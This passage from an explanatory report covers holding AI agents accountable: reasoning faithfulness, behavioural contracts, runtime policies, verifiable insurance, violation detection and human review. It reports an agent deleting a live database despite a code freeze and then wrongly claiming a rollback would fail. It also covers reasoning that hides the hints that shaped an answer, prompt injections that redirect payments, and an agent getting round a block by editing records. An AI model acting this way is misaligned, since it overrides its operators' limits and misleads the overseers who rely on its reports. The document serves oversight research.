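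Wang also distinguishes approvals by whether they could have stopped the action. Some agent software can pause a transfer until a person decides, while other software reports the transfer only after it has happened. An ordinary log might list both as "reviewed", but only a review before the transfer could have saved the $48,000.

Wang, who works at a company called Ond Holdings, tested whether the system could correctly choose to allow an action, simulate it first, ask for approval or block it. It chose correctly in all 96 traces, compared with 58% for a set of fixed rules. The traces came from only 24 scenarios, and Wang has not published these or the system's exact thresholds, so nobody else can check the perfect score. About half of the expected receipts from the agent software were missing, because the test deliberately included software that reports little. A certificate can also show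 that the agent assumed the supplier had changed banks without showing that the supplier really had.

### Whether stated reasons are the real reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a trace can include this reasoning. The payment agent might have written, "The supplier has announced a new account, so the details are valid." The company can quote this sentence, but it can't assume the sentence explains why the agent paid. Researchers call stated reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer.

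In a common test, researchers give a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert prefers answer C. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. In a 2025 test by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. It used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, and the hints influenced 10,276 answers. Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of its influenced answers, the lowest rate, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 89.9%, the highest. Some models are therefore much more faithful than the 2025 results suggested, but even the best one omitted the hint about one time in ten.

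A keyword search also found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. A hospital that stored only what its agent told the patient would lose many of these acknowledgements.

These percentages are uncertain. In earlier work, Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The tests also used exam questions rather than payment or triage decisions, and they did not include the newest commercial models.

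Faithfulness also depends on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises studies which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem, but that models often continue writing long after they have settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) examines this by inserting errors into the reasoning and checking whether they affect what follows. An agent may need little reasoning to pay what looks like an ordinary invoice, so its explanation of that payment could be less reliable than most.

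Written reasoning can still suggest what to investigate. If the agent wrote that a familiar logo made further checks unnecessary, the company could remove the logo and see whether the agent still paid. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, describes this kind of test, in which researchers change the factors given as decisive in the model's reasoning and check whether its behaviour changes as that reasoning implies. For one past payment, the test has the same limits as any other replay.

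### Deriving the decision with a logic solver

VERDICT, a system that researchers presented in *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), takes the decision away from the language model. It determines whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial:

1. A language model translates the trial's entry requirements into logical conditions, such as "age is at least 18".
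2. It extracts the relevant facts from the patient's record. It marks each one as observed, filled in under a stated policy for missing data, or unknown.
3. A logic solver, which is a program that determines whether a set of conditions can all be true together, derives the decision.
4. The solver then finds the smallest change to the facts that would reverse the decision. The researchers call these facts the pivotal conditions.
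5. The language model explains the result in words.

The researchers also tested systems in which a language model makes the decision. They took patients whom these systems had rejected, edited the records so that the stated reasons for rejection no longer applied, and ran the systems again. The systems changed their decision in only 26.6% to 65.0% of cases. A clinician found only about 80% of a sample of the edits valid, so invalid edits may explain some of the unchanged decisions, but probably not most of them.

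With VERDICT, changing the pivotal conditions always reverses the decision, because the solver derives both from the same logical formulas. This is a mathematical guarantee about the formulas, so it does not cover errors the language model makes when it translates the trial's text or the patient's record into logic. On 363 pairs of patients and trials, VERDICT with GPT-5-mini disagreed with the reference answers 59 times. The researchers attributed 10 of these to translation errors and 31 to different treatment of missing information. Most of the rest arose because the reference answers used a looser standard than strict eligibility. The patient records were synthetic, and real hospital notes are messier.

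If a fact is unknown, VERDICT assumes whatever would make the patient eligible, where possible, and lists the assumption. Missing information would therefore be a serious problem if a hospital used the same design in triage to decide whether patients were "eligible" to stay at home. If a patient had not mentioned chest pain, and no policy covered the gap, the system would assume that she had none. But it would also list this assumption in the record, so the agent could ask her about chest pain before giving advice.

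A payment agent built this way could still pay the forged invoice. The language model might wrongly enter "account on file: yes" because the supplier's name is familiar, and the solver would then correctly derive "pay" from a false fact. But the company could see that the decision depended on that entry and could find the error by checking the supplier's file.

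## Behavioural commitments and the detection of violations

A complete record of a run shows what the agent did, but an auditor still needs a standard to judge it by. Suppose the company had decided, before the agent made its first payment, that the agent may pay only accounts on an approved list. Anyone with the trace and the list can then check whether the $48,000 transfer followed the rule, regardless of how the agent performed in its 3,000 test runs. Such a rule is a behavioural commitment. It governs the agent's conduct, is fixed before the agent acts, and can be checked against the trace of a single run. A run whose trace breaks the commitment is a violation, whether or not harm followed.

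The company has to fix the rule in advance because after a loss each party would prefer a different one. The agent's provider could propose a rule that the agent happened to follow, and the company could propose one that the agent happened to break.

### Origins of the idea

The computer scientist Munindar Singh developed a theory of commitments between software agents in the 1990s. Researchers at the time often defined the meaning of an agent's message by the beliefs and intentions behind it. Singh objected that outsiders cannot verify an agent's beliefs, but they can check whether it did what it committed to do. In his notation, C(x, y, p, q) means that x is committed to y to bring about q if p becomes true. For example, the agent's provider (x) could commit to the company (y) that the agent will ask a person before paying (q) if an invoice names a new account (p).

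Joshua Kroll, Joanna Huey and colleagues applied a similar idea to automated decisions about people in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). Their standard of procedural regularity requires an authority to apply the same procedure to everyone and to settle on it before knowing whom a particular decision will affect. The authority can publish a digital fingerprint of a secret procedure in advance. It can later prove mathematically that it used that procedure, while keeping the procedure secret, but the proof does not show that the procedure was good.

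In *From Cloud-Native to Trust-Native*, Li (2025) proposes that each AI agent sign a machine-readable policy before it joins a task, and that every entry in its log cite that policy's fingerprint. An auditor would then know which version of the rules applied to a given payment. Li does not test this protocol.

### Agent Behavioral Contracts

Programmers have long attached conditions to ordinary software, for instance that a function must receive a positive number. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, extends this practice, called design by contract, to AI agents. His contracts have four parts:

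- Preconditions must hold before the agent starts. The company might require that the agent has a current list of suppliers.
- Invariants must hold at every step, such as "no customer's bank details appear in a message".
- Governance rules restrict the agent's actions, such as "no payment above $50,000".
- Recovery mechanisms correct certain violations, for instance by telling the model to rewrite a rude email.

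Invariants and governance rules can be hard or soft. A single violation of a hard rule breaches the contract, but an agent may break a soft rule if it recovers within a set number of steps.

Because language models vary from run to run, Bhardwaj does not demand perfect compliance. An agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies its contract if both of these conditions hold for sessions that meet the preconditions:

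P(every hard rule holds at every step) ≥ p

P(whenever the share of soft rules that hold falls below 1 − δ, it returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps) ≥ p

Suppose the company has ten soft rules and chooses p = 0.99, δ = 0.1 and k = 3. The agent may break one soft rule at any time. If it breaks two at once, it has three steps to return to breaking one or none. It must meet this requirement in at least 99% of sessions, and it must keep every hard rule throughout at least 99% of sessions.

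This is another distributional guarantee. It allows the agent to break a hard rule in 100 of 10,000 sessions, and the session with the $48,000 payment could be one of them. But the log of that session would record which rule the agent broke and at which step. The company can therefore establish a violation in a single session, even though the contract as a whole guarantees only a rate of compliance.

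Bhardwaj calculates how much recovery can help. If steps are independent, an agent that complies with probability 99% at each step has a 36.6% chance of completing 100 steps without a violation. If each correction succeeds 95% of the time, the chance that every violation gets corrected is at least 95%. Even with recovery, though, the agent still breaks a rule about once per 100 steps on average. That may be acceptable when the violation is a rude email that the agent can rewrite before sending. But a correction after the $48,000 has left the account is too late, so rules about irreversible actions need to be hard constraints.

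He tested the contracts in 1,980 sessions with seven models from six vendors. In the main comparison, some agents received the contract's rules in their instructions, and a monitor asked them to redo responses that broke a soft rule. Others got the same tasks without the rules. In the sessions with contracts, the software detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that went unnoticed in the others. Compliance with hard rules ranged from 88% to 100%, and corrections succeeded 17% to 100% of the time, depending on the model.

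The number of detected violations shows that a contract makes misconduct detectable, but it doesn't show that agents behave better under one. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, classified whether each response broke any of the 12 rules, so many of the violations rest on its assessment of another model's tone or helpfulness.

Bhardwaj also built a benchmark of 200 written scenarios, on which his software found every violation. He notes that this shows only that the software implements the contracts correctly, because the scenarios involve no live agent. He designed the contracts, the detector and the test himself, and has applied for a patent, so the results need independent confirmation.

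### Rules about the whole run

Some violations are invisible to anyone who looks at one action at a time. An agent may have permission to read a confidential database and permission to email outsiders, yet leak data by doing one after the other. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, therefore define a policy as a function of everything that has happened in the run so far:

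π(A, P, s*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

Here A is the agent's identity, P is the sequence of steps it has taken, s* is the action it is about to take, and Σ contains shared facts about the company's other agents. The result is the probability that the action would violate the policy, which is 0 or 1 for most rules. The same inputs must give the same result so that an auditor can reproduce it later.

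An agent could get round a block on paying new accounts by entering the account in the supplier's file and trying again. Each step may be permissible by itself, but a rule about the whole run could forbid the agent to pay any account that it added or changed in the same run, unless a person has approved the payment since. To apply such a rule, the software can keep a short list of accounts that the agent has added or changed and update it at each step, rather than reread the whole trace every time.

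Kaptein and colleagues use this definition to compare common safeguards. Ordinary access control is a special case that ignores P, so it can deny an agent the payment tool but cannot base that decision on what the agent did earlier. An instruction in the agent's prompt makes violations less likely, but it does not check anything.

A company can apply the same rule before an action, when it can still prevent a violation, or afterwards, when it can only detect one. A company that rents its agent from another firm may only be able to check afterwards, because some services provide logs but no way to intercept an action.

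When several policies apply, Kaptein and colleagues combine their results into the probability that the action violates at least one:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

If 20 policies each give a harmless-looking 5%, v is 64%, and the software might block an action that no single policy would have blocked. The formula also treats the policies as independent, which they may not be. For accountability, rules that return 0 or 1 are more useful, because a score of 64% does not establish that the agent violated any policy.

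The paper contains no experiments, and it illustrates the framework with a product from Kyvvu, a company Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with. The paper also acknowledges that an agent that can write and run its own code may act outside the software that checks it.

### Verifiable agent insurance

Hua and colleagues have built a working system, which they call verifiable agent insurance, that covers every step from setting a rule to deciding whether an agent broke it. An agent's provider makes promises about the agent's conduct and deposits money behind each one. A user who shows that a run broke a promise receives a fixed payout.

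Each promise consists of a predicate φ, a small program that tests a trace T, and parameters θ, which adapt the predicate to a particular agent. The result φ(T; θ) is either "satisfied" or "violated", and the same trace and parameters always give the same result. In the payment rule, φ tests whether every payment goes to an approved payee and stays under a cap, and θ specifies the payment tool, the approved payees and the cap. Hua and colleagues wrote four other predicates, which cover permission for destructive actions, the scope of the agent's work, the recipients of data, and the number or total value of actions.

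For the $48,000 payment, the process would run as follows:

1. The provider registers the promise on a blockchain, a public ledger that nobody can alter afterwards. The ledger stores the size of the payout and fingerprints of φ and θ.
2. When a session starts, the software creates a signing key for it. The provider registers the matching public key and the company's payout address.
3. Before each tool call, the software sends the company a signed checkpoint that announces the call, and it waits until the company's computer has stored this checkpoint.
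4. After each new record, it signs another checkpoint, which contains the session's identifier, the number of records so far and a fingerprint of all of them. It also puts some checkpoints on the ledger, by default after ten new records or 30 seconds.
5. The company discovers the loss and files a challenge. It names the session and the promise, attaches its newest checkpoint and pays a bond, which it loses if the challenge fails.
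6. The provider has three days to send the trace and the parameters to an independent verifier.
7. The verifier checks them against the fingerprints and checkpoints, then runs φ and submits the verdict.
8. If the verdict is "violated", the company receives the payout and gets its bond back. Otherwise the bond goes to the provider.

Hua and colleagues filed 16 test challenges on a public blockchain, and each ended as the rules required. Two of them show why the company should keep its own checkpoints. In both, the agent wrote a file outside its permitted folder, and the provider deleted the entry for that write before putting any fingerprint of the trace on the blockchain. The remaining trace showed no violation, so the user without a signed checkpoint lost the challenge. The other user had a signed checkpoint and won because the trace no longer matched it.

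The company also wins if the provider misses the deadline or sends a trace that does not match. This gives providers a reason to keep good records, but it means a payout alone does not prove the agent broke its commitment.

Recording and signing took less than 80 milliseconds per tool call, and putting a session's checkpoints on the ledger cost less than one cent. But the system depends on the provider having installed the recording software correctly, on each entry being true when the software wrote it, and on the verifier being honest. Hua and colleagues suggest that a cryptographic proof could eventually replace the verifier.

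### Three versions of the $48,000 payment

Suppose the provider has promised that the agent will pay only accounts on the company's approved list, and no more than $50,000 at a time. The supplier's old account is on the list, and the fraudster's is not. One entry in the trace records a $48,000 payment by the agent to the fraudster's account, so φ returns "violated". The verifier does not need to know why the agent made the payment, whether it usually gets payments right, or whether the account belonged to a fraudster.

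The same advantage would have helped with Lobstar Wilde, the agent that gave away its tokens. Hua and colleagues point out that a payment cap would have made the transfer a violation whatever the agent intended, provided the trace had recorded the amount.

Suppose that a week before the payment, the fraudster tricked an employee into changing the supplier's account on the approved list. The agent looks up the account, finds it on the list and pays. The payment complies with the rule but is still wrong. An auditor would be right to clear the agent if this was the only rule it had to follow, but the company's handling of the list would then need an audit. If the company had committed to phoning suppliers before changing their accounts, the auditor could check whether anyone made the call. A fraudster could also have altered the phone number on file, so the extra rule helps only if the records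 it depends on are reliable.

Under verifiable agent insurance, the provider registers a fingerprint of θ, which includes the approved payees, at the start. If the fraudster put his account on the company's working list after that, the payment would be a violation because the registered version would not include his account, but if he did so before registration, the payment would comply. The drawback of this protection is that the provider has to register a new promise whenever the company wants to add a genuine supplier.

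In another version, the rule allows payments to new accounts if a person approves them first. An employee says he approved this one over the phone, but the company's software has no field for approvals. The verdict is undecidable, because the record would be the same whether or not he approved it.

The company could have avoided this by wording the rule as "No payment to a new account unless the trace contains a matching approval." This rule is about the record itself, so if the trace is complete and contains no matching approval, the payment is a violation. The permission rule of Hua and colleagues works this way, and it requires the approval to match the exact tool call, including the account and the amount. A payment that somebody had approved only over the phone would also count as a violation, which is defensible if everyone knew beforehand that only recorded approvals count.

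### Rules for triage

A hospital could commit its agent to sending every patient who reports crushing chest pain to the emergency department. If the patient who died typed those words and the agent advised her to stay at home, the agent violated the commitment. If she had unusual symptoms that no commitment covered, the advice could be wrong without violating any. If nobody kept a record of the conversation, it would be impossible to determine whether the agent had violated a commitment.

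Patients do not describe their symptoms in the words of a rule. If a patient writes that it feels "like someone sitting on my chest", someone has to judge whether that counts as crushing pain. Hua and colleagues limit their system to objective rules, which a program can check, and exclude subjective ones, which need interpretation. Most of what makes triage advice good or bad is subjective in this sense, because a clinician weighs symptoms, age and history together.

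The hospital can still commit itself to a procedure, such as requiring the agent to ask about chest pain, breathlessness and fainting before it advises anyone to stay at home. It could also require a clinician to review the case whenever the set of urgency levels that the agent already produces contains "emergency department" but the agent recommends less urgent care. The patient's set contained "emergency department", "doctor this week" and "stay at home", so advising her to stay at home without a review would have clearly violated this rule. The reviews would take up a lot of clinicians' time if many patients' sets contained "emergency department", and a clinician might also have sent her home. But her family could find out from one record whether the hospital had followed its procedure.

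### How many violations the system finds

Hua and colleagues tested their predicates on three benchmarks. AgentDojo plants malicious instructions in the material an agent reads, for example to make it send money to an attacker. In τ³-bench, customer-service agents handle airline and shop requests under a written policy. ClawsBench gives agents office tasks in a simulated workplace.

For τ³-bench and ClawsBench, they repeated the evaluation with an updated harness that records more information in fixed fields that a program can read. In τ³-bench, for instance, the agent gained a tool for asking the user to approve an exact action, where previously the user might have typed "yes, go ahead" in the chat.

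| Benchmark and model | Runs with a violation | Detected, original records | Detected, structured records | False alarms, original | False alarms, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GLM-4.7-Flash | 266 | 94.4% | not tested | 7 of 97 | not tested |
| AgentDojo, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 161 | 91.9% | not tested | 9 of 97 | not tested |
| τ³-bench, GLM-4.7-Flash | 123 | 16.3% | 62.6% | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
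| τ³-bench, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 151 | 19.2% | 57.6% | 1 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| ClawsBench, GLM-5.2 | 8 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 3 of 51 | 5 of 51 |
| All | 709 | 63.6% | 79.8% | 6.7% | 7.4% |

The totals for structured records include AgentDojo's original results. Of the 709 violating runs, 427 come from AgentDojo, so it dominates the average. Excluding AgentDojo, the system detected only 18% of violating runs with the original records and 59% with structured ones.

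AgentDojo's attacks most closely resemble the forged invoice because both trick the agent into sending something to the wrong place, which is easy to detect with a list of permitted destinations. The violations in τ³-bench are harder to detect because they often depend on what the agent and the customer said to each other. Even with structured records, the system missed 81 violating runs that required judging whether the agent's statements to the customer had any basis in the customer's messages or the tool outputs. A triage agent's advice would be hard to check for the same reason.

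The detection rates also depend on how runs were labelled as containing a violation. For AgentDojo, Hua and colleagues used the benchmark's own test of whether an attack had succeeded. For τ³-bench and ClawsBench, they had three language models (Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3) label every run and took the majority label. Two people then labelled 30 runs from each of these two benchmarks and settled their disagreements by discussion. The models' majority label matched theirs on 27 of the 30 τ³-bench runs and 24 of the 30 ClawsBench runs.

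The agreement figure for ClawsBench overstates how well the labellers agree about violations. The human labellers found five violations in their 30 runs, and the models had found only one of those five. Because most runs contain no violation, labellers can agree on most runs even if they rarely agree on which ones contain a violation. With so few violations and such uncertain labels, the 37.5% for ClawsBench means little.

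A run also counts as detected if the system finds any violation in it, even if the labellers marked a different one. In 44 of the 49 runs detected in τ³-bench with the original records, the system flagged at least one rule that the labellers had also marked. In the other five, the agent had broken a rule, but the system may have flagged the wrong one. Such errors hardly affect a detection rate, but they matter a great deal to someone defending a single decision.

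Nearly all the violating runs came from two small models: GLM-4.7-Flash, which broke rules in 123 of 164 runs on τ³-bench, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which did so in 151 of 163. The stronger GLM-5.2 broke rules in only 8 of 60 runs on ClawsBench. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the system would detect the rarer violations of a more capable agent.

### Why the false alarms occur

In most of the false alarms, the system applied the rule correctly. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to email hotel details to their wife and gives her address. The system flags the email because the address is not on the list of permitted recipients. The agent broke the promise as the provider had worded it, but the user had clearly authorised the email. Information that appeared only in free text, as here, caused 15 of the 22 false alarms with structured records.

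The other seven false alarms came from unclear policies. A ClawsBench rule tells agents to read a document before sharing it outside the company. One agent shared a file without opening it, after the user had named the file and asked the agent to share it. The predicate applied the rule literally, while the three models that labelled the run considered the rule's purpose. In another case, an agent reread a document more often than a limit on repeated requests allowed. The models found no violation, but the human labellers agreed with the system that there was one, so at least one of the alarms counted as false may have been correct.

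A provider that had registered these promises would have to pay for such alarms under its own rule. It can avoid this by writing narrower promises, but it could make them so narrow that they protect nobody. If the promise were a cap of $1 million per payment, for example, an agent could send $48,000 to a fraudster without breaking it. The company should read the promises before relying on a provider's claim that its agent has never broken one.

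However a promise is worded, a violation cannot be detected if the trace does not show the relevant action. Hua and colleagues discuss an incident in which an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol entered a faulty command that deleted files from a user's home directory. A promise could have required the user's approval for that exact command. But the record of a command does not list the files it will delete, so no predicate could have checked whether the user had agreed to lose them.

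### What one alarm proves

These detection rates look less impressive when violations are rare. Suppose the agent breaks a rule in 1% of its runs, and the system performs as it did across the three benchmarks. In 10,000 runs, the results would be roughly these:

| | Original records | Structured records |
|---|---|---|
| Violating runs that raise an alarm | 64 | 80 |
| Violating runs that it misses | 36 | 20 |
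| Compliant runs that raise an alarm | 664 | 731 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 9% | 10% |

Only about one alarm in ten would be correct, or about one in 100 if the agent broke a rule in only one run in 1,000. Someone who knew only that an alarm had gone off would have very weak, purely statistical evidence against the agent.

But each alarm is linked to a rule and a trace of the agent's actions. An investigator can open the trace, find the tool call that triggered the alarm and compare the account number with the approved list. If the account is not on the list, the agent broke the rule, and it no longer matters that nine alarms out of ten are false. The trace is individualised evidence because the payment itself produced the entry.

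At five minutes each, checking the 811 alarms in the right-hand column would take about 68 hours. Reviewers who have to dismiss nine false alarms for every real one may also stop reading carefully. The payment rule should produce a smaller share of false alarms than this average, because a transfer always has an account number and an amount in fixed fields, and most of the false alarms arose where the user had given permission only in free text.

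The absence of an alarm proves much less, because reviewing alarms does not reveal the 20 violations that raised none. After an obvious loss like the $48,000 one, the company can check the trace against every rule even if the system raised no alarm. But if a violation causes no visible harm, probably nobody will look for it.

### Drift detection

Another way to monitor an agent is to look for drift, a gradual change in its behaviour. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, argue that an agent can become unsafe while staying within its permissions, for instance after a model update. Their system estimates this risk by comparing the agent's recent actions with its earlier ones, and they stress that a single observation is not enough. They have not yet tested the system's performance.

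In their example, a transfer of $4,800 looks normal by itself, but five in a row to the same destination suggest that someone is splitting a large sum to avoid attention. A company that foresees this pattern can make a commitment that rules it out. If the agent may send no more than $10,000 a day to any new account, the third such transfer in a day breaks the rule, and nobody has to estimate anything.

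In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) describe a behavioural fingerprint, a summary of an agent's conduct over a period such as 30 days. It includes measures such as response time, the share of requests the agent refuses and the average size of its trades. If one of these measures moves too far from its normal value, someone may have secretly replaced the model. Ramil and colleagues also prove that a replacement escapes detection if every measure stays within its tolerance.

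A single bad decision will usually stay within the tolerance too. Suppose the agent makes 3,000 payments in 30 days, and all but the $48,000 payment average $5,000. That payment raises the average by about $14, or 0.3%. A threshold low enough to catch that would produce alarms all the time.

Drift detection is more useful for problems that no rule covers. After a software update, for example, the agent might mostly stop looking up suppliers' old account numbers. If no commitment required the lookup, skipping it would not be a violation, but a monitor could detect that lookups had fallen from 95% of payments to 10%. The company could then make the lookup a commitment, and an auditor could check each later payment against it.

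## What can be done when the action cannot be undone

When nobody can reverse an action, at least one check has to come before it. Suppose an auditor checks the trace the morning after the payment and finds that the agent broke its commitment to pay only approved accounts. The company can assign blame and may be able to claim a payout, but the fraudster still has the $48,000.

Agents do not always allow such a check. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists, among other failures, an agent returning control to the user only after it has begun or finished the step that matters, when intervention is late or impossible.

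### Reversible, compensable and excluded actions

*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) divides agents' actions into three classes. A reversible action can be reliably undone, for example because software keeps the old version of a file that the agent overwrites. A compensable action, such as deleting too many rows from a database with a recent backup, causes limited harm that can be measured from records and covered by money set aside beforehand. An excluded action can cause harm that nobody can credibly repair or measure in advance. This class includes data leaks, irreversible transfers and physical effects.

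It can be hard to tell in the moment whether an action can be undone. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the software company Replit when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that a code freeze was in force and that the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. Afterwards the agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself.

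The deletion looked irreversible only because the agent that caused it said it was. Before an agent starts work, a company should therefore find out which actions it can undo, for instance by restoring a backup as a test. The freeze also seems to have been an instruction the agent could ignore rather than a block in the software. Replit later began separating customers' live databases from their development databases.

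### A test before the action and another after it

Bindschaedler and his co-authors built a system called Recourse for compensable actions. The agent's operator registers a contract on a blockchain and locks up money behind it. For a command that deletes rows from one named part of a database, the software would let the agent act only if the contract met roughly these conditions:

1. The command can affect only the named part of the database.
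2. A recent backup exists, and the software is able to restore it.
3. The contract names the records that will prove what happened, such as a receipt signed by the database provider.
4. The contract covers only losses that someone can measure, such as lost rows and minutes of downtime.
5. The payout formula gives an amount for every possible result of the restoration.
6. The locked money covers the largest possible payout on top of all open claims.

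If the command deletes too much, the software restores the backup first, and the payout covers only the remaining loss. Suppose the contract pays $1 per lost row and $10 per minute of downtime, up to $1,000. The agent deletes 5,000 rows too many, the backup restores 4,600 of them, and the database is down for 30 minutes. The payout is then $400 for the lost rows plus $300 for the downtime, or $700.

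A second test is whether the formula can settle the claim without anyone's judgement. For that, the receipts must show that the command stayed within the named part of the database, and must record what the restoration achieved and how much loss remained. If they do, the system pays unless someone challenges the claim within a set period. If a receipt is missing or the backup was out of date, the claim goes to an arbitrator. If the failure also leaked data, Recourse does not cover the harm from the leak.

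In simulations, Recourse reduced uncompensated harm by 49.8% (95% confidence interval ±12.6 percentage points) compared with a system that only checks permissions and restores what it can. The simulations used artificial database work with injected failures, so the figure does not predict the reduction at a real company.

In one set of runs, uncompensated harm fell from 5,000 units to 2,470. Payouts accounted for 1,198 units of the reduction, and the other 1,332 came from actions that Recourse blocked. Checking actions beforehand therefore reduced uncompensated harm slightly more than paying out afterwards, even for harm that money can repair. An escrow account run by a single company did equally well, so the blockchain is useful only if the parties trust no one to hold the money.

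The evidence from more realistic tests is thinner. When the researchers tried Recourse with real database software on their own computer, the operator's side signed all the receipts. Recourse's rules treat such receipts as too weak for a payout without an arbitrator.

Recourse would not have covered the $48,000 payment. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude irreversible transfers and physical effects, whatever the contract's cap, and say that such actions need "hard approvals". The two invented cases are both excluded, but for different reasons. The company knows before it pays that the possible loss is $48,000, but it cannot count on getting the money back. In the triage case, nobody can reverse the patient's death or measure the loss.

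### Approval of the exact action

A hard approval holds a payment until a person has approved the specific amount and account. This prevents every payment the reviewer would reject, but it delays the ones they approve. A reviewer can miss a forgery too, so approval moves part of the problem from the agent to a person.

People often approve an agent's actions without looking at them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files, and the user's review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval, since the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the user was approving. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Similarly, the prompt "Pay this invoice for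 $48,000?" would leave out that the supplier has never used the account before.

A clearer display may not be enough to help people catch an agent's mistakes. In user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed small but consequential errors when they read an agent's list of steps. With a new screen that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

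Reviewers may also relax as an agent becomes more reliable. Participants in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) were content to confirm an agent's steps less often when its accuracy was high. That saves time on average, but reviewers are then less attentive when a rare error occurs. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* raises the same concern about medical AI that has worked well for months and then suddenly malfunctions.

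### How well clinicians catch errors

The most direct evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have planted errors in AI advice to see whether physicians follow them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan, each with 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. This group's diagnostic scores averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the other half, and the statistically adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

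Explanations do not reliably protect clinicians from biased AI's errors. *From model failure to system harm* cites an experiment with 457 clinicians in which biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations made no significant difference.

Citations can make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, first alone and then with an AI system's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and the study did not assign the apparent support at random,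 so harder questions may explain part of the gap.

The forged invoice could mislead a reviewer in the same way. An employee who doubts the new account might open the invoice, see the account number under a familiar logo, and approve the payment.

Some results are more encouraging. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 5,264 AI-assisted readings of tissue samples. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 readings, and only 12 of these met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an error. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a real-world trial that found no sign that doctors copied the chatbot's content into their notes, but the trial did not test how they handled planted errors.

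Review can also work well for documents. *For the record*, a review of speech recognition in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in automatically generated notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. One likely reason is that a clinician who attended the visit can compare the note with her memory of it. An employee who approves a payment is unlikely to know the supplier's account number by heart, so he needs to check it against the supplier's file or by phone. Reviewers also find omissions harder to detect than visible mistakes, and in triage the decisive error may be a question the agent never asked.

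Signals about how reliable an AI's recommendations are can help reviewers. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which were wrong. Some physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The traffic-light signal would not help with an error that all the models make.

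An employer can also measure how alert its reviewers are. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output and checking whether the user catches them. The company could mix 20 forged invoices into a year's approvals and block their payment. If the employee approved four of them, the company would know it needs a stronger check than his approval.

Another option is to reverse the roles, so that a person decides and AI looks for mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a study of such a tool across 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. But having a person decide gives up much of the time an autonomous agent would save.

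### Caps, holding periods and signed mandates

A payment cap limits the loss even if nobody recognises the fraud. If the agent may send at most $5,000 a day to an account it has not paid before, the fraudster needs ten days to collect $48,000, and the company has that long to notice. But a genuine supplier with a new bank account must also wait, unless a person approves the full payment.

A holding period gives a company time to cancel a transfer before it becomes irreversible. Suppose the company's software holds every first payment to a new account for 24 hours. At an annual interest rate of 6%, a day's delay on $48,000 costs a genuine supplier about $8. But the hold achieves nothing if the first sign of fraud is a reminder from the real supplier three weeks later. The company has to use the day to check the payment, for example by asking the supplier to confirm the change of account through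 contact details the company had before the invoice arrived.

A signed mandate specifies in advance what an agent may buy and how it may pay. Google developed a protocol for such mandates. Google and Mastercard have contributed it and a related standard to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, describes mandates as a lasting record of what the user authorised.

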